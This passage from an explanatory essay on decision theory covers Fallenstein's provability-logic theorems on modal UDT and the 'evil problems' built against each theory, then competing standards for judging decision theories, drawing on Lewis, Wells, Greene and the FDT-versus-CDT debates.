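The same obstacle appears when two programs play the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's code. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) points out that no program gets the best possible result against every opponent. For any program X, someone can write an opponent that stays silent with every program except X. This resembles Discrimination, since the opponent checks who the other player is. More generally, an opponent can reward or punish any feature of a program's code.

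Barasz and colleagues then consider a narrower class of programs, which respond only to what they can prove about how the other player behaves. These programs treat two opponents the same if the opponents always behave alike, even if their code differs. But if two programs in the class behave differently against at least one member, some other member stays silent with the first and confesses against the second.

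TrollBot is an opponent that stays silent only with programs it can prove would stay silent with a player who always confesses. A sensible program confesses against such a player, so TrollBot confesses against the program. The program therefore loses because of how it behaves towards a third player. In Problem 2, by contrast, the predictor doesn't respond to anything the agent in the room does elsewhere.

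Programs in this class can also predict only so much. If a program confesses against a player who always confesses, some slow-moving opponents will confess against it even though they would have cooperated with a more patient program. Barasz and colleagues still don't rule out a useful standard of optimality. They think one of their programs may be good enough against the opponents one could expect to meet, since a TrollBot is unlikely to arise naturally, but they don't know how to formalize that idea.

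## A proof in provability logic

drnickbone's argument against TDT leaves two things vague: what exactly counts as a decision theory, and how someone can build a problem around a theory's answer to that same problem. In late 2014, Benja Fallenstein, co-author of *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, published definitions that settle both. With them, Fallenstein proved that every decision theory of a certain kind does worse than some very simple rival on some fair problem. A second theorem followed a day later and is more encouraging. For every fair problem of this kind, some version of UDT is optimal.

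Both theorems are about agents that choose by searching for mathematical proofs, so they need a language for talking about what can be proved.

### Statements about proofs

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers with addition and multiplication, and it allows proof by induction. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so PA can express statements such as "this program returns act 1" and "PA proves that this program returns act 1".

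If p is a statement, □p means "PA proves p". Gödel–Löb logic (GL) combines the box with "and", "or", "not" and "if". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, provability logic grew out of theorems by Kurt Gödel in 1931 and Martin Löb in 1953, and logicians have studied it since the early 1970s.

GL is useful because it leaves out nearly everything about arithmetic but describes provability exactly. *A primer on provability logic* explains that GL proves a formula if and only if PA proves every arithmetical statement of that form. A computer can always decide whether GL proves a formula, which no computer can do for PA.

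Everything below assumes that PA proves only true statements, which PA can't prove about itself. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves "if PA proves p, then p is true", then PA proves p. Suppose p is "0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" means that PA is consistent. If PA proved that, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1. So a consistent PA can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

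### Turning agents and problems into formulas

*From halting oracles to modal logic* shows how to translate a program into GL. In a simplified version of its example, the payoff is 10 if the agent takes act 1 and 5 if it takes act 2. The agent takes act 1 if PA proves "if I take act 1, the payoff is 10", and otherwise takes act 2.

Let a stand for "the agent takes act 1" and u for "the payoff is 10". The two programs then come down to two lines:

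- a is true exactly when □(if a, then u) is true.
- u is true exactly when a is true.

If we replace u with a in the first line, we get that a is true exactly when PA proves "if a, then a". PA proves this, so the agent takes act 1 and gets 10.

In the second line, a stands outside any box because the program that sets the payoff can run the agent and use its output. The agent can't run that program, because the program would then run the agent and neither would ever finish. The agent can only prove things about the payoff, so u appears only inside a box.

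Fallenstein's definitions keep this difference. A modal agent is a list of GL statements such as "the agent takes act 1" and "the agent takes act 2", and GL proves that exactly one of them is true. A decision problem is a similar list of statements about which outcome occurs, with blanks for the statements about the agent's acts. Outcomes are ranked in levels, with level 1 the best. A decision theory is a list of statements about acts, with blanks for the statements about outcomes, and every blank must be inside a box.

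Combining a decision theory with a problem creates a circular definition, because the act depends on what PA proves about the outcome and the outcome depends on the act. Such a definition can fail because no agent satisfies it, as with "the agent takes act 1 exactly when it doesn't take act 1". It can also fail to specify a particular agent because every agent satisfies it, as with "the agent takes act 1 exactly when it takes act 1".

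Putting the circular references inside boxes removes both troubles. An agent that takes act 1 exactly when PA proves that it does will take act 1, because PA proves it by Löb's theorem. An agent that takes act 1 exactly when PA does *not* prove that it does also takes act 1, but PA can't prove it. By GL's fixed point theorem, whenever all the circular references are inside boxes, there is a statement without circularity that fits the definition, a computer can find it, and GL proves any two such statements equivalent. Every decision theory therefore takes one definite act on every decision problem and gets one definite outcome.

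### Fairness as something GL can prove

A problem is extensional if any two agents that take the same act get the same outcome. Fallenstein calls it provably extensional if GL proves this. Often, one can show that a problem is provably extensional just by checking that the blanks for the agent's acts are all outside boxes.

Newcomb's problem passes when the predictor runs the agent's program and fills box B if the program takes one box. It fails if she fills box B only when PA proves that the agent will take one box. Suppose one agent always takes one box, and another takes one box if PA is consistent and both boxes otherwise. PA is consistent, so both agents take one box. The first gets $1,000,000, but the second gets nothing, because PA can't prove its own consistency and so can't prove that the second agent will take one box.

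This definition is narrower than the policy-based definitions of fairness, because a modal agent observes nothing before it acts. It also ignores running time.

### The evil problem

Take any modal decision theory, and call it the victim. Fallenstein builds a problem that works as follows:

- If the agent's act differs from the act the victim takes on this same problem, the agent gets level 1.
- If the agent's act is the same as the victim's, the agent gets level 2.

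The fixed point theorem makes the phrase "on this same problem" legitimate, even though the phrase looks circular. Fallenstein first considers the victim facing a problem that compares the victim's act with itself. The theorem provides a statement, B, describing what the victim does there. Fallenstein then keeps B fixed and leaves a blank only for the act of whichever agent is choosing. When the victim is the one choosing, its act matches B, so B correctly describes what the victim does on the finished problem.

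The blank for the agent's act is outside any box, so the problem is provably extensional. The outcome depends on the agent's act, not on whether the agent is the victim. Any agent that takes the victim's act, including the victim, gets level 2. Any agent that takes another act gets level 1, including one that always takes that act without any reasoning.

The construction works for every modal decision theory, provided the problem has at least two acts and two levels. That includes a combined theory, if GL can express how the theory classifies problems and what its components do.

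### UDT on its own evil problem

Fallenstein's version of UDT comes from cousin_it's *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*. Like the form of UDT that Soares and Fallenstein describe, it tries the outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through the acts in order and takes the first for which PA proves "if I take this act, I get this outcome". If it finds no such proof for any outcome, it takes act 1.

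Suppose there are two acts and two levels, and this version of UDT is the victim. Its act always matches its own act, so PA proves that it gets level 2 whatever it does. It searches in this order:

1. "If I take act 1, I get level 1." PA proves that level 1 is out of reach, so it could prove this sentence only by proving that UDT doesn't take act 1. But finding the proof would make UDT take act 1, and PA would have proved something false. So there is no proof.
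2. "If I take act 2, I get level 1." There is no proof of this either, for the same reason.
3. "If I take act 1, I get level 2." PA proves this easily, so UDT takes act 1.

UDT gets level 2, and any agent that takes act 2 gets level 1.

A version of UDT with stronger axioms can do better. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* describes how to build these axioms up. PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 is PA+1 plus the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. We write UDT-n for the version of UDT that searches for proofs in PA+n, so UDT-0 uses PA itself.

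An agent wins the problem built from UDT-0 by taking act 2, because UDT-0 takes act 1. To prove this, the agent has to rule out that UDT-0 finds a proof at step 1 or step 2. The argument above relied on the assumption that PA proves only truths, which PA can't assume about itself. The stronger systems rule this out as follows.

Suppose UDT-0 found a proof at step 1. PA would then prove that UDT-0 doesn't take act 1. But UDT-0 would take act 1 because of the proof, and PA could prove this too, so PA would be inconsistent. PA+1 rules this out because it has an axiom stating that PA is consistent.

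Suppose instead that UDT-0 found a proof at step 2, so PA proves that UDT-0 doesn't take act 2. PA+1 already proves that step 1 fails, so it could also prove that UDT-0 does take act 2. Since PA+1 contains everything in PA, it would then be inconsistent. PA+2 can rule out this inconsistency, though PA+1 can't, so PA+2 proves that UDT-0 takes act 1. UDT-2 therefore takes act 2 and gets level 1.

UDT-1 also gets level 1, but less directly. PA+1 can't prove that UDT-0 takes act 1, but it can prove that UDT-0 takes act 1 unless PA+1 is inconsistent. If PA+1 were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so UDT-1 would find a proof in its first search and take act 1. This argument can be formalized in PA+1, so PA+1 proves "if UDT-1 takes act 2, then UDT-0 takes act 1", which is enough for UDT-1 to take act 2.

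But UDT-1 and UDT-2 have evil problems of their own. On the problem built from UDT-1, UDT-1 takes act 1 for the same reasons UDT-0 did on its own problem, and gets level 2. The table shows the level each agent gets on four two-act evil problems.

| Agent | Built from UDT-0 | Built from UDT-1 | Built from UDT-2 | Built from "always take act 2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDT-0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| UDT-1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
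| UDT-2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| UDT-3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always takes act 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

UDT-3 gets level 1 in every column, but only because the table has no column for the problem built from UDT-3. The agent in the bottom row does well on the first three problems without proving anything, because it happens to prefer the act that UDT doesn't take. It would do badly on any ordinary problem where act 1 is better.

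### The optimality theorem

Fallenstein's second theorem is that for every provably extensional problem, adding some true statement to PA as an axiom makes UDT optimal on that problem.

In such a problem, each act leads to one particular level, whoever takes it, so there is a true list of which act leads to which level. In the problem built from UDT-0, act 1 leads to level 2 and act 2 leads to level 1. UDT-0 fails because the list can be hard to work out. Fallenstein adds this list to PA as an axiom.

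The proof then has two parts. The first shows that UDT can prove "if I take the best act, I get the best available level", where the best act is the one that leads to the highest level on the list (the first such act if several tie). If UDT takes that act, it does the same as an agent that always takes it, so by extensionality it gets the same outcome, which the axiom specifies. UDT can follow this reasoning, so it can find the proof.

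The second part shows that UDT doesn't stop earlier at a misleading proof. Such proofs are possible because logic counts any "if" statement as true when its first half is false. An agent that certainly won't take act 1 could prove "if I take act 1, I get level 1", however bad act 1 is. Suppose UDT found a proof that some act leads to a level better than the best available. It would take that act and, since its axioms are all true, get that level. But no agent can get that level, so there is no such proof, and UDT reaches the proof for the best available level.

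Fallenstein, Nate Soares and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had first proved a version of this theorem for agents that search only proofs of limited length. According to *Third-person counterfactuals*, this result came out of a two-day visit by Easwaran. The three compared UDT with other agents, rather than with what UDT itself could have done differently, because other agents seemed easier to reason about. To their surprise, they had a proof very quickly.

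A commenter suggested a more general result, which Fallenstein then proved. On any provably extensional problem, UDT does at least as well as a rival theory if UDT's axioms let it prove which act the rival takes and what the rival gets. UDT searches for proofs from the best level down. If it finds nothing better before it reaches the rival's act and level, it finds a proof for that pair and takes the same act.

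Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff found a further improvement that removes the need for special axioms for each problem. Any GL statement without blanks is either provable or refutable once we add a strong enough consistency axiom to PA. For example, neither PA nor PA+1 can prove or refute "UDT-0 takes act 1 on its own evil problem", but PA+2 proves it. Every entry in a problem's list of acts and levels is a statement of this kind, so for each problem there is some n such that PA+n proves the whole list. UDT-n and all later versions are then optimal on the problem.

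The n that a problem requires depends on how deeply its boxes are nested. "PA proves p" is one box deep, and "PA proves that PA proves p" is two deep. PA+n settles every statement without blanks whose boxes are nested at most n deep, so UDT-n is optimal on every provably extensional problem of depth at most n.

### Every problem has a winner, but no theory wins every problem

The theorems sound contradictory if we ignore the order of "every" and "some":

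- For every provably extensional problem, some modal decision theory is optimal on it.
- No modal decision theory is optimal on every provably extensional problem.

For each provably extensional problem, every version of UDT at or above some level wins. But no single version wins on all of these problems, because the problem built from UDT-n always requires a higher version. Similarly, every whole number has a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others.

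Dai argues from a theory for each kind of problem to one theory for both kinds. This step works when the list of problems is finite and known beforehand. Each problem on the list needs some n, and the version of UDT with the largest of these is optimal on the whole list, without having to classify the problems first. The step fails for the set of all provably extensional problems, because there is no largest n.

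For problems written in GL, a computer program can read the problem, work out which rung it needs, and use that version of UDT. A computer can determine whether any GL statement without blanks is true, so the program can work out what each act leads to and take the best one. This combined theory is optimal on every provably extensional problem in Fallenstein's framework. It isn't a counterexample to the first theorem because it isn't a modal decision theory: it handles problems of any nesting depth, whereas a single GL formula has a fixed depth.

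The program avoids defeat only as long as the problems are written in GL. A problem written as an ordinary program could run the combined theory on the problem's own description and give level 1 to agents that choose differently. The combined theory would first have to be extended to cover such problems, but any extension that always returns an answer can also be run inside a problem built to defeat it.

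Commenters on *Third-person counterfactuals* propose a compromise that stays within GL. The agent tries PA first, moves to PA+1 if it can't tell what an act leads to, and continues up to some limit. They hope that raising the limit would bring the agent ever closer to optimal. For any fixed limit, though, the agent follows a single modal decision theory and has an evil problem.

### Does the added axiom give away the answer?

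In the theorem's original form, the axiom lists what every act leads to. An agent using almost any sensible decision theory would choose well if it had the true payoffs and could prove that they applied to it. The theorem adds that a UDT agent with this information won't be misled by its own proofs.

The improved version is harder to dismiss. "PA+1 is consistent" doesn't mention acts or outcomes, and the same axiom works for every problem up to a given depth of nesting. Someone who relies on PA presumably already believes that PA is consistent, and has little reason not to believe the same of PA+1, so the axiom expresses a general trust in arithmetic.

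Someone still has to choose n, and an agent whose n is too low may get no sign of it. For example, UDT-0 finds a valid proof at step 3 of its evil problem and acts on it, without learning from its search that UDT-1 would have got a better outcome.

One commenter on Fallenstein's first post thinks the evil problems have little to do with wisdom. In the commenter's view, each problem contains a calculation that is slightly too hard for the victim, so a rival that can do the calculation does better. The victim would do just as well as the rival if someone told it the result. This describes UDT-1's advantage over UDT-0 fairly well. It explains less about why the agent that always takes act 2 wins, since that agent calculates nothing.

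The comment also gives no reason to think that a single theory could be optimal on every problem, because adding an axiom about UDT-0's act to UDT-0 produces a new theory with its own evil problem.

### When the outcome depends on a proof about the agent

The optimality theorem covers problems where the outcome depends on what the agent does when it is run. It doesn't cover problems where the outcome depends on what someone can prove about the agent, such as the version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor searches for a proof.

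No modal decision theory wins both of the following problems. In the first, the agent gets a good outcome if and only if PA proves that it takes act 1. The second is the same, except that PA must prove that it takes act 2. An agent that always takes act 1 wins the first problem, and one that always takes act 2 wins the second.

If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so every box would be true. A modal decision theory's choice depends on the problem only through boxes, so it would then take the same act in both problems. PA can prove this. So if PA proved that a theory takes act 1 in the first problem and act 2 in the second, it would also prove that PA is consistent, which it can't do.

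Using a stronger system for each successive search doesn't always help with such problems either. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* considers a version of UDT that does this. One act yields 5, and the other yields 10 or 0, depending on what a predictor can prove about the agent. The predictor uses a stronger system than any the agent uses, but still can't always predict what the agent does. In one problem of this form, this version of UDT gets less than an agent that always takes the same act.

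A last example is outside the theorem even though nothing about it seems unfair. There are two acts and three levels:

- Act 2 always leads to level 2.
- Act 1 leads to level 1, unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take act 1. In that case, act 1 leads to level 3.

PA proves only truths, so no agent takes act 1 if PA has proved that it won't. Every agent that takes act 1 therefore gets level 1, and every agent that takes act 2 gets level 2, so the problem is extensional. But GL can't prove that the problem is extensional, because it can't prove that PA proves only truths.

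The better choice is obviously act 1, and an agent that always takes it gets level 1. UDT-0 takes act 2.

To see why, suppose PA proves "if UDT-0 takes act 1, it gets level 3". UDT-0 can always prove that act 2 leads to level 2, so it takes act 1 only if it first finds a proof that act 1 leads to level 1 or level 2. If it finds one, PA has proved that act 1 leads to two different levels, and therefore that UDT-0 doesn't take act 1. Act 1 leads to level 3 exactly when PA proves that UDT-0 doesn't take it.

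So if PA proves that act 1 leads to level 3 for UDT-0, then act 1 does lead to level 3 for UDT-0. PA can carry out this argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves that act 1 leads to level 3 for UDT-0. UDT-0 therefore has a valid proof that act 1 would give it the worst outcome. It takes act 2, so the statement "if UDT-0 takes act 1, it gets level 3" is true only because UDT-0 doesn't take act 1.

UDT-0 would take act 1 only if PA were inconsistent. PA is consistent but cannot prove it, so UDT-0 evaluates act 1 by what would happen if PA were inconsistent. An inconsistent PA would prove everything, including that UDT-0 doesn't take act 1, so act 1 would then lead to level 3.

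UDT-1 avoids the mistake because its extra axiom rules that case out. If PA is inconsistent, UDT-1 takes act 1 in its first search. A proof in PA that UDT-1 doesn't take act 1 would therefore also prove that PA is consistent, and by Gödel's theorem, PA can prove that only if it is inconsistent. PA+1 takes PA's consistency as an axiom, so it can prove that no such proof exists and that act 1 leads to level 1. UDT-1 therefore takes act 1 and gets the best outcome. But if we replace PA with PA+1 in the problem's description, UDT-1 takes act 2.

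## What it means for a decision theory to perform well

On the evil problem built from UDT-0, UDT-0 gets level 2, while an agent that always takes act 2 gets level 1. Suppose level 1 is worth $10 and level 2 is worth $5. Whether UDT-0 has performed badly depends on what we compare it with. The alphabetical examiner pays $10 only to agents who pick X because it comes first in the alphabet. The table applies four standards to UDT-0 on its evil problem, which is fair, and to a money-seeker on the examiner's problem, which is unfair.

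| Standard | UDT-0 on its evil problem | Money-seeker with the examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Does as well as any other agent | Fails ($5 against $10) | Fails ($0 against $10) |
| Does as well as it would have done by choosing otherwise | Passes ($5 either way) | Passes ($0 either way) |
| Does as well as a rival after hearing what the rival does | Passes | Fails |
| Does best on average over likely problems | Depends on the probabilities | Depends on the probabilities |

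### Other agents and other choices

The strictest standard, and the one "optimal" refers to, compares an agent with every other agent. It counts a worse result against an agent even if the agent could have done nothing about it.

We can instead ask what the same agent would have got by choosing differently. If UDT-0 had taken act 2, the problem's calculation of UDT-0's act would also have returned act 2, and UDT-0 would still have got $5, so its choice cost it nothing. The money-seeker's choice cost her nothing either, because the examiner wouldn't have paid her for Y.

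This standard is lenient because it takes the agent's theory as given. A money-seeker who picks Y on a whim also passes, even if she would be much better off with a different theory.

Whether a theory meets this standard also depends on what we hold fixed when we imagine the agent choosing differently. A causal theorist holds fixed whatever the act doesn't cause, including a calculation that someone finished yesterday. If that calculation returned act 1, UDT-0 would have got $10 by taking act 2, so on this view it fails the standard. Defenders of CDT and FDT can therefore both accept the standard and still disagree about which theories meet it, as they disagree about Newcomb's problem.

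Proofs about what would have happened don't settle whether a decision theory chose well. If we trusted UDT-0's misleading proof about act 1 in the earlier three-level problem, we would conclude that it chose optimally. We would see no sign of a mistake, because UDT-0 can prove an outcome for each act.

### Telling the agent what its rival does

The commenter who thought evil problems have little to do with wisdom, whom *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* identifies only as Paul, proposed a weaker standard. If we tell a UDT agent what a rival does on a fair problem, she should do at least as well as the rival, since she can always copy it. Paul thought we need some such allowance anyway, because a UDT agent with ten years to think can't hope to match a rival with eleven.

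UDT-0 lacks a fact that would help it on the evil problem, whereas the money-seeker already has all the facts she needs. If we tell UDT-0 that a rival takes act 2 on the evil problem and gets $10, it can do the same, because the problem still penalises the act chosen by the original UDT-0, which didn't have this information. But if we tell the money-seeker that an alphabetical agent picked X and got $10, she picks X and gets nothing.

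The commenter soon found a counterexample to the weaker standard. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the probability that box B is full equals the probability that a UDT agent takes one box after hearing that a CDT agent takes both. Call this probability q. The two agents then expect:

- CDT agent: q × $1,000,000 + $1,000.
- UDT agent who has heard what the CDT agent does: q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000.

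The UDT agent gets q × $1,000 less than her rival. If she always takes one box, she gets $1,000,000 and her rival gets $1,001,000. If she copies her rival, box B is empty and both get $1,000. The information doesn't help her because the simulated agent has it too.

In this version, the chance of a full box changes smoothly with q. This shows that evil problems don't need a sudden jump, which the commenter had also wondered about, where a tiny change in the victim's probabilities moves the prize to another box.

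This doesn't contradict the earlier theorem about matching a rival, which requires UDT to prove both what the rival does and what the rival gets. Suppose the UDT agent also hears that the CDT agent gets $1,001,000. Since the problem is fair, she concludes that taking both boxes would pay her the same amount, and she takes both. The simulated agent hears this too and takes both, so box B is empty and the CDT agent gets only $1,000. Nobody could truthfully have told the two UDT agents that the CDT agent gets $1,001,000, so the theorem doesn't apply.

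### Averaging over likely problems

The fourth standard fits Dai's aim, in the 2019 discussion, of finding good trade-offs on the problems we expect to face. Dai counted realistic problems as fair and was wary of narrower classes. Dai could see no reason to define a narrower class except to study the technical properties of particular theories or to justify not solving the other problems. Leong wanted to know which problems a theory could always get the best result on, and these may not include every realistic problem.

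Some unfair problems are realistic. A maths teacher who gives marks only to pupils who use the method taught in class resembles the alphabetical examiner. Another participant in the discussion mentions that toddlers' demands can be so specific that no general method will always satisfy them. Someone who expects to deal with such teachers and toddlers has reason to care how well her theory handles them. She has less reason to worry about an evil problem, unless somebody is likely to build one from her own theory.

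Suppose an agent may meet three kinds of problem, each with $10 at stake. One examiner pays only agents who follow the alphabet, and a rival examiner pays only agents who weigh payoffs. The third kind is an ordinary choice between an option that pays $10 and one that pays nothing, and the better option comes first in the alphabet half the time. A combined agent follows the alphabet when she recognises the alphabetical examiner, and otherwise weighs payoffs. If both examiners read an agent's whole procedure and pay only pure types, the agents expect these amounts per problem:

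| Alphabetical examiner | Rival examiner | Ordinary choice | Alphabetical agent | Money-seeker | Combined agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 80% | $5 | $9 | $8 |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | $5 | $6 | $2 |
| 40% | 20% | 40% | $6 | $6 | $4 |
| 50% | 10% | 40% | $7 | $5 | $4 |

When the two examiners are equally likely, they give the alphabetical agent and the money-seeker the same amount on average, so the money-seeker ends up with more because of the ordinary choices. The alphabetical agent catches up only when the examiner who favours her is much more common than the other.

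The combined agent does worse than the money-seeker in every row, because she loses the rival examiner's payment and gains nothing from the alphabetical one. If the examiners instead check only the rule that returned the final answer, she collects $10 every time. So whether a combined theory is worth having depends on what the examiners check as well as how common they are.

The standard also depends on someone's estimate of how likely each problem is. One commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* accepts that AI systems might face the kind of simulations these problems describe, but asks why such a system should assume its beliefs about which problems it will face are accurate.

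### The symmetry argument

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026) replies to *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a critique published the same year by a blogger called Bentham's Bulldog. The critique denies that FDT always gets its followers more. One of its examples is Newcomb's Revenge, a game that favours two-boxers.

The reply gives each problem a weight, multiplies each theory's payoff by the weight, and adds up the results. It uses these payoffs:

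| Problem | FDT agent | CDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Newcomb's Apology | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Mind reader who favours CDT | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Mind reader who favours FDT | $1,000,000 | $0 |

If Revenge and Apology have equal weights, FDT gains as much on one as it loses on the other. The same goes for the two mind readers. Only Newcomb's problem is left, so FDT is ahead overall by $999,000 times that problem's weight.

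The reply compares this situation to no-free-lunch theorems, according to which, roughly, no method beats the others on average across every possible problem. It recommends starting from a view about which problems are likely.

Reversing Newcomb's problem does not cancel FDT's lead over CDT. Suppose a predictor fills box B only if she forecasts two-boxing, and the agent knows this. CDT and FDT agents then both take the two boxes, and each gets $1,001,000.

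The argument depends on weighting the problems equally. Suppose Newcomb's problem has a 10% weight, Revenge 30%, Apology 15%, and each mind reader 22.5%. FDT gains $99,900 from Newcomb's problem but loses $150,000 on Revenge and Apology together, so CDT is ahead by $50,100. Equal weights make sense if we know nothing about who might reward which theory, but we know something about real people. For example, Bentham's Bulldog observes that academic philosophers tend to think FDT's followers are silly, which makes those followers sad.

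Evil problems don't cancel this way. The opposite of UDT-0's evil problem pays $10 for choosing the same action as UDT-0 and $5 for choosing the other. UDT-0 gets $5 on the original and $10 on the opposite, an average of $7.50. UDT-1 can prove enough about UDT-0 to differ from it on the original and match it on the opposite, so it gets $10 on both. UDT-1 has its own evil problem, and how much that matters again depends on how likely an agent is to face it.

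*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* also claims that FDT has an advantage in ordinary life, where people often reward those they expect to keep their word. For example, an employer may hire someone only if she thinks he won't slack off. One commenter doubts that FDT would even tell Parfit's stranded traveller to pay a human driver. The driver predicts whether she will pay by reading her face, and however accurate he is, he isn't running her decision procedure. If the commenter is right, FDT's advantage is smaller in real cases than in problems where the predictor simulates the agent.

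### Whether success measures rationality

Even if we agreed on how to measure success, a causal theorist could deny that the more successful agent is the more rational one. One-boxers ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so smart. David Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), answers that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational".

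Lewis then asks whether one-boxers have to accept that a good enough predictor could reward irrationality whatever rationality turns out to be. He concludes that they don't. Suppose a predictor announces that she will leave a million only for people who make the choice that EDT calls irrational:

1. If EDT calls one-boxing irrational, one-boxing is strong evidence of a million, so EDT recommends it.
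2. If EDT calls two-boxing irrational, two-boxing is strong evidence of a million, so EDT recommends it.
3. If EDT ranks them equally, neither choice is irrational and there is never a million. Two-boxing is then better by $1,000, so they aren't equal after all.

Each possibility is self-contradictory, so no predictor can openly reward choices that are irrational under EDT. Lewis describes a standoff in which EDT's followers can consistently treat their wealth as evidence for their theory, and CDT's followers can consistently deny that it is.

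An evil problem built from EDT avoids this result because it rewards other agents for differing from an EDT agent. The EDT agent can tell that a simulation of her will match whatever she does, so she expects the same payoff from each act, and neither act is irrational. She still gets less than someone who takes the other act.

Ian Wells develops Lewis's reply in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019). In his example, an observer puts the million in box B only for people with blue eyes. Blue-eyed Blue takes one box and gets rich, while green-eyed Green takes both and stays poor. Green chose better but never had a chance at the million. Wells thinks the same is true of two-boxers in Newcomb's problem, because wealth is evidence of rationality only among people who had equal opportunities.

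He then describes a problem meant to give everyone equal opportunities. A fair coin decides whether a box holds a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or, pointlessly, buy it for $3,000. A predictor who has forecast her choice sets a light as follows:

| | Forecast: takes it for free | Forecast: buys it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque | On | On or off, by coin toss |
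| Bill | On or off, by coin toss | Off |

The agent can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. If the predictor is perfect, an EDT agent who looks will buy the box whether the light is on or off. When the light is on, a box she buys must hold the cheque, so she gains $3,000. If she takes it for free, there is a one-in-three chance that it holds the bill, so she expects to gain about $2,667. When the light is off, buying the box loses about $3,667 on average, and taking it for free loses $4,000.

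Since the box is equally likely to hold the cheque or the bill, an EDT agent who looks at the light and then buys loses $2,000 on average. She foresees this, so she pays $2,000 not to look and then takes the box for free, which reduces her average loss to $1,000. A CDT agent looks, takes the box for free whatever she sees, and gains $1,000 on average. Wells concludes that this time EDT's followers are poorer because they choose badly.

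*Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* disputes this, arguing that Wells's example could describe any of four different problems and that EDT's followers do at least as well as CDT's in each. One example may not settle much anyway. Weatherson (2024) says in *Why ain't evidentialists rich?* that for almost any two theories, we can find cases where one does better on average than the other.

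Others question what opportunity and success mean. In a Frankfurt case, someone acts on her own, but another person would have made her do the same thing if she had been about to do otherwise. Many philosophers say she had no opportunity to act differently. In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2019) argues that anyone who says this can't also defend two-boxers by saying they never had an opportunity to get more than $1,000. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow (2021) has a two-boxer argue that the sign of rationality is how much wealth people create in the long run, rather than how much they have.

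Both sides could agree to compare agents only when their circumstances are the same apart from their choices and whatever those choices make a difference to. But they would still disagree about whether choosing one box makes a difference to what is in box B.

### Testing theories like treatments

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, thinks we should choose between theories by their success but denies that Newcomb's problem vindicates EDT. The success of EDT's followers there "does not generalize", because they end up poor when the boxes are transparent.

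Greene treats a decision problem as an imagined experiment. In Newcomb's problem, if we vary the act and hold fixed everything it doesn't cause, taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more. If we instead vary the decision theory, starting from a time when the agent could still adopt a different one, theories that recommend one-boxing make their followers richer. Both experiments measure causal effects, so someone can favour one-boxing without giving up causal reasoning. Greene prefers the second experiment because, although ignorance and bad luck can stop people from getting what they want, it would be odd if rationality did too.

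In an ideal test of a decision theory, the agent's beliefs are accurate, she has unlimited ability to think, and the reward doesn't refer to the theory she uses. Greene compares this to testing a flu treatment. Nobody would expect the treatment to cure people who only think they have the flu, or prefer a placebo because somebody had poisoned all the patients who got the real treatment.

The third condition excludes the alphabetical examiner but not an evil problem. Greene suspects that no theory does best on every problem that meets the conditions. He therefore says only that the rational act in a given problem is one recommended by a theory that does best on that problem. By this standard, act 2 is rational in UDT-0's evil problem. But an agent who applied the standard by looking up the best theory for each problem would be using a combined theory, which can have its own evil problem.

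Greene also describes less idealised tests, which fix a set of problems, a time limit and the agent's abilities, then compare weighted averages. These tests are a version of the fourth standard.

Greene finds faults in several earlier theories that aim at success. For example, Edward McClennen's "resolute choosers" stick to plans they have actually made. If they first hear of Newcomb's predictor when the boxes are already in front of them, they have no plan to keep, so they take both. In Christopher Meacham's theory, an agent follows the strategy she would have chosen before she had any evidence. If she evaluates strategies causally, her choice depends on the probability she would have given to the prediction not having been made yet, and Greene doubts that this probability can be specified.

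The result of a test also depends on which people it includes. Bentham's Bulldog repeats a case from the philosopher Will MacAskill, in which taking the left box is free and taking the right box costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times put a bomb in the left box if she predicted that the agent would take the right one. She left a note saying that she predicted this, so the bomb is there. FDT recommends the left box. Among everyone who faces this predictor, people who would take the left box nearly always find no bomb and save $100, but among those who have read this note, the ones who take the left box burn to death.

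Bentham's Bulldog concludes that each theory does best by its own measure, so calling one of these measures "success" assumes what the argument is meant to prove.

### Does limiting the test to fair problems favour one side?

A similar complaint comes up in a forum dispute about logical decision theory (LDT), a family that includes TDT, UDT and FDT. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10, and the other can accept, or refuse and leave both with nothing. Suppose the proposer is a rock with "$9" written on it, which always demands $9. An LDT agent accepts the remaining $1, since refusing won't change the rock, but refuses the same offer from a proposer who would have asked for less if they had expected a refusal. Two LDT agents probably settle on $5 each, so a rock gets more from an LDT agent than another LDT agent does.

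A defender of LDT calls this game unfair because the LDT agent responds to how the other player reached her demand. A critic answers that, by this standard, LDT agents are themselves unfair players, and that people who follow a theory can reasonably expect to meet others who follow it. The critic therefore objects to excluding games against LDT agents and then calling LDT the best theory.

The defender also argues that nobody can profit by sending a rock to play in their place. An LDT agent who knows that someone made the rock for this purpose can accept its demand for $9 with probability just under 5/9. At 55%, for example, the rock gets $4.95 on average, which is less than the $5 its maker could have got by playing fairly. This argument works for rocks made to exploit the agent, but a rock that nobody made for that purpose still gets $9.

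## Weighing decision theories by how likely each is to be right

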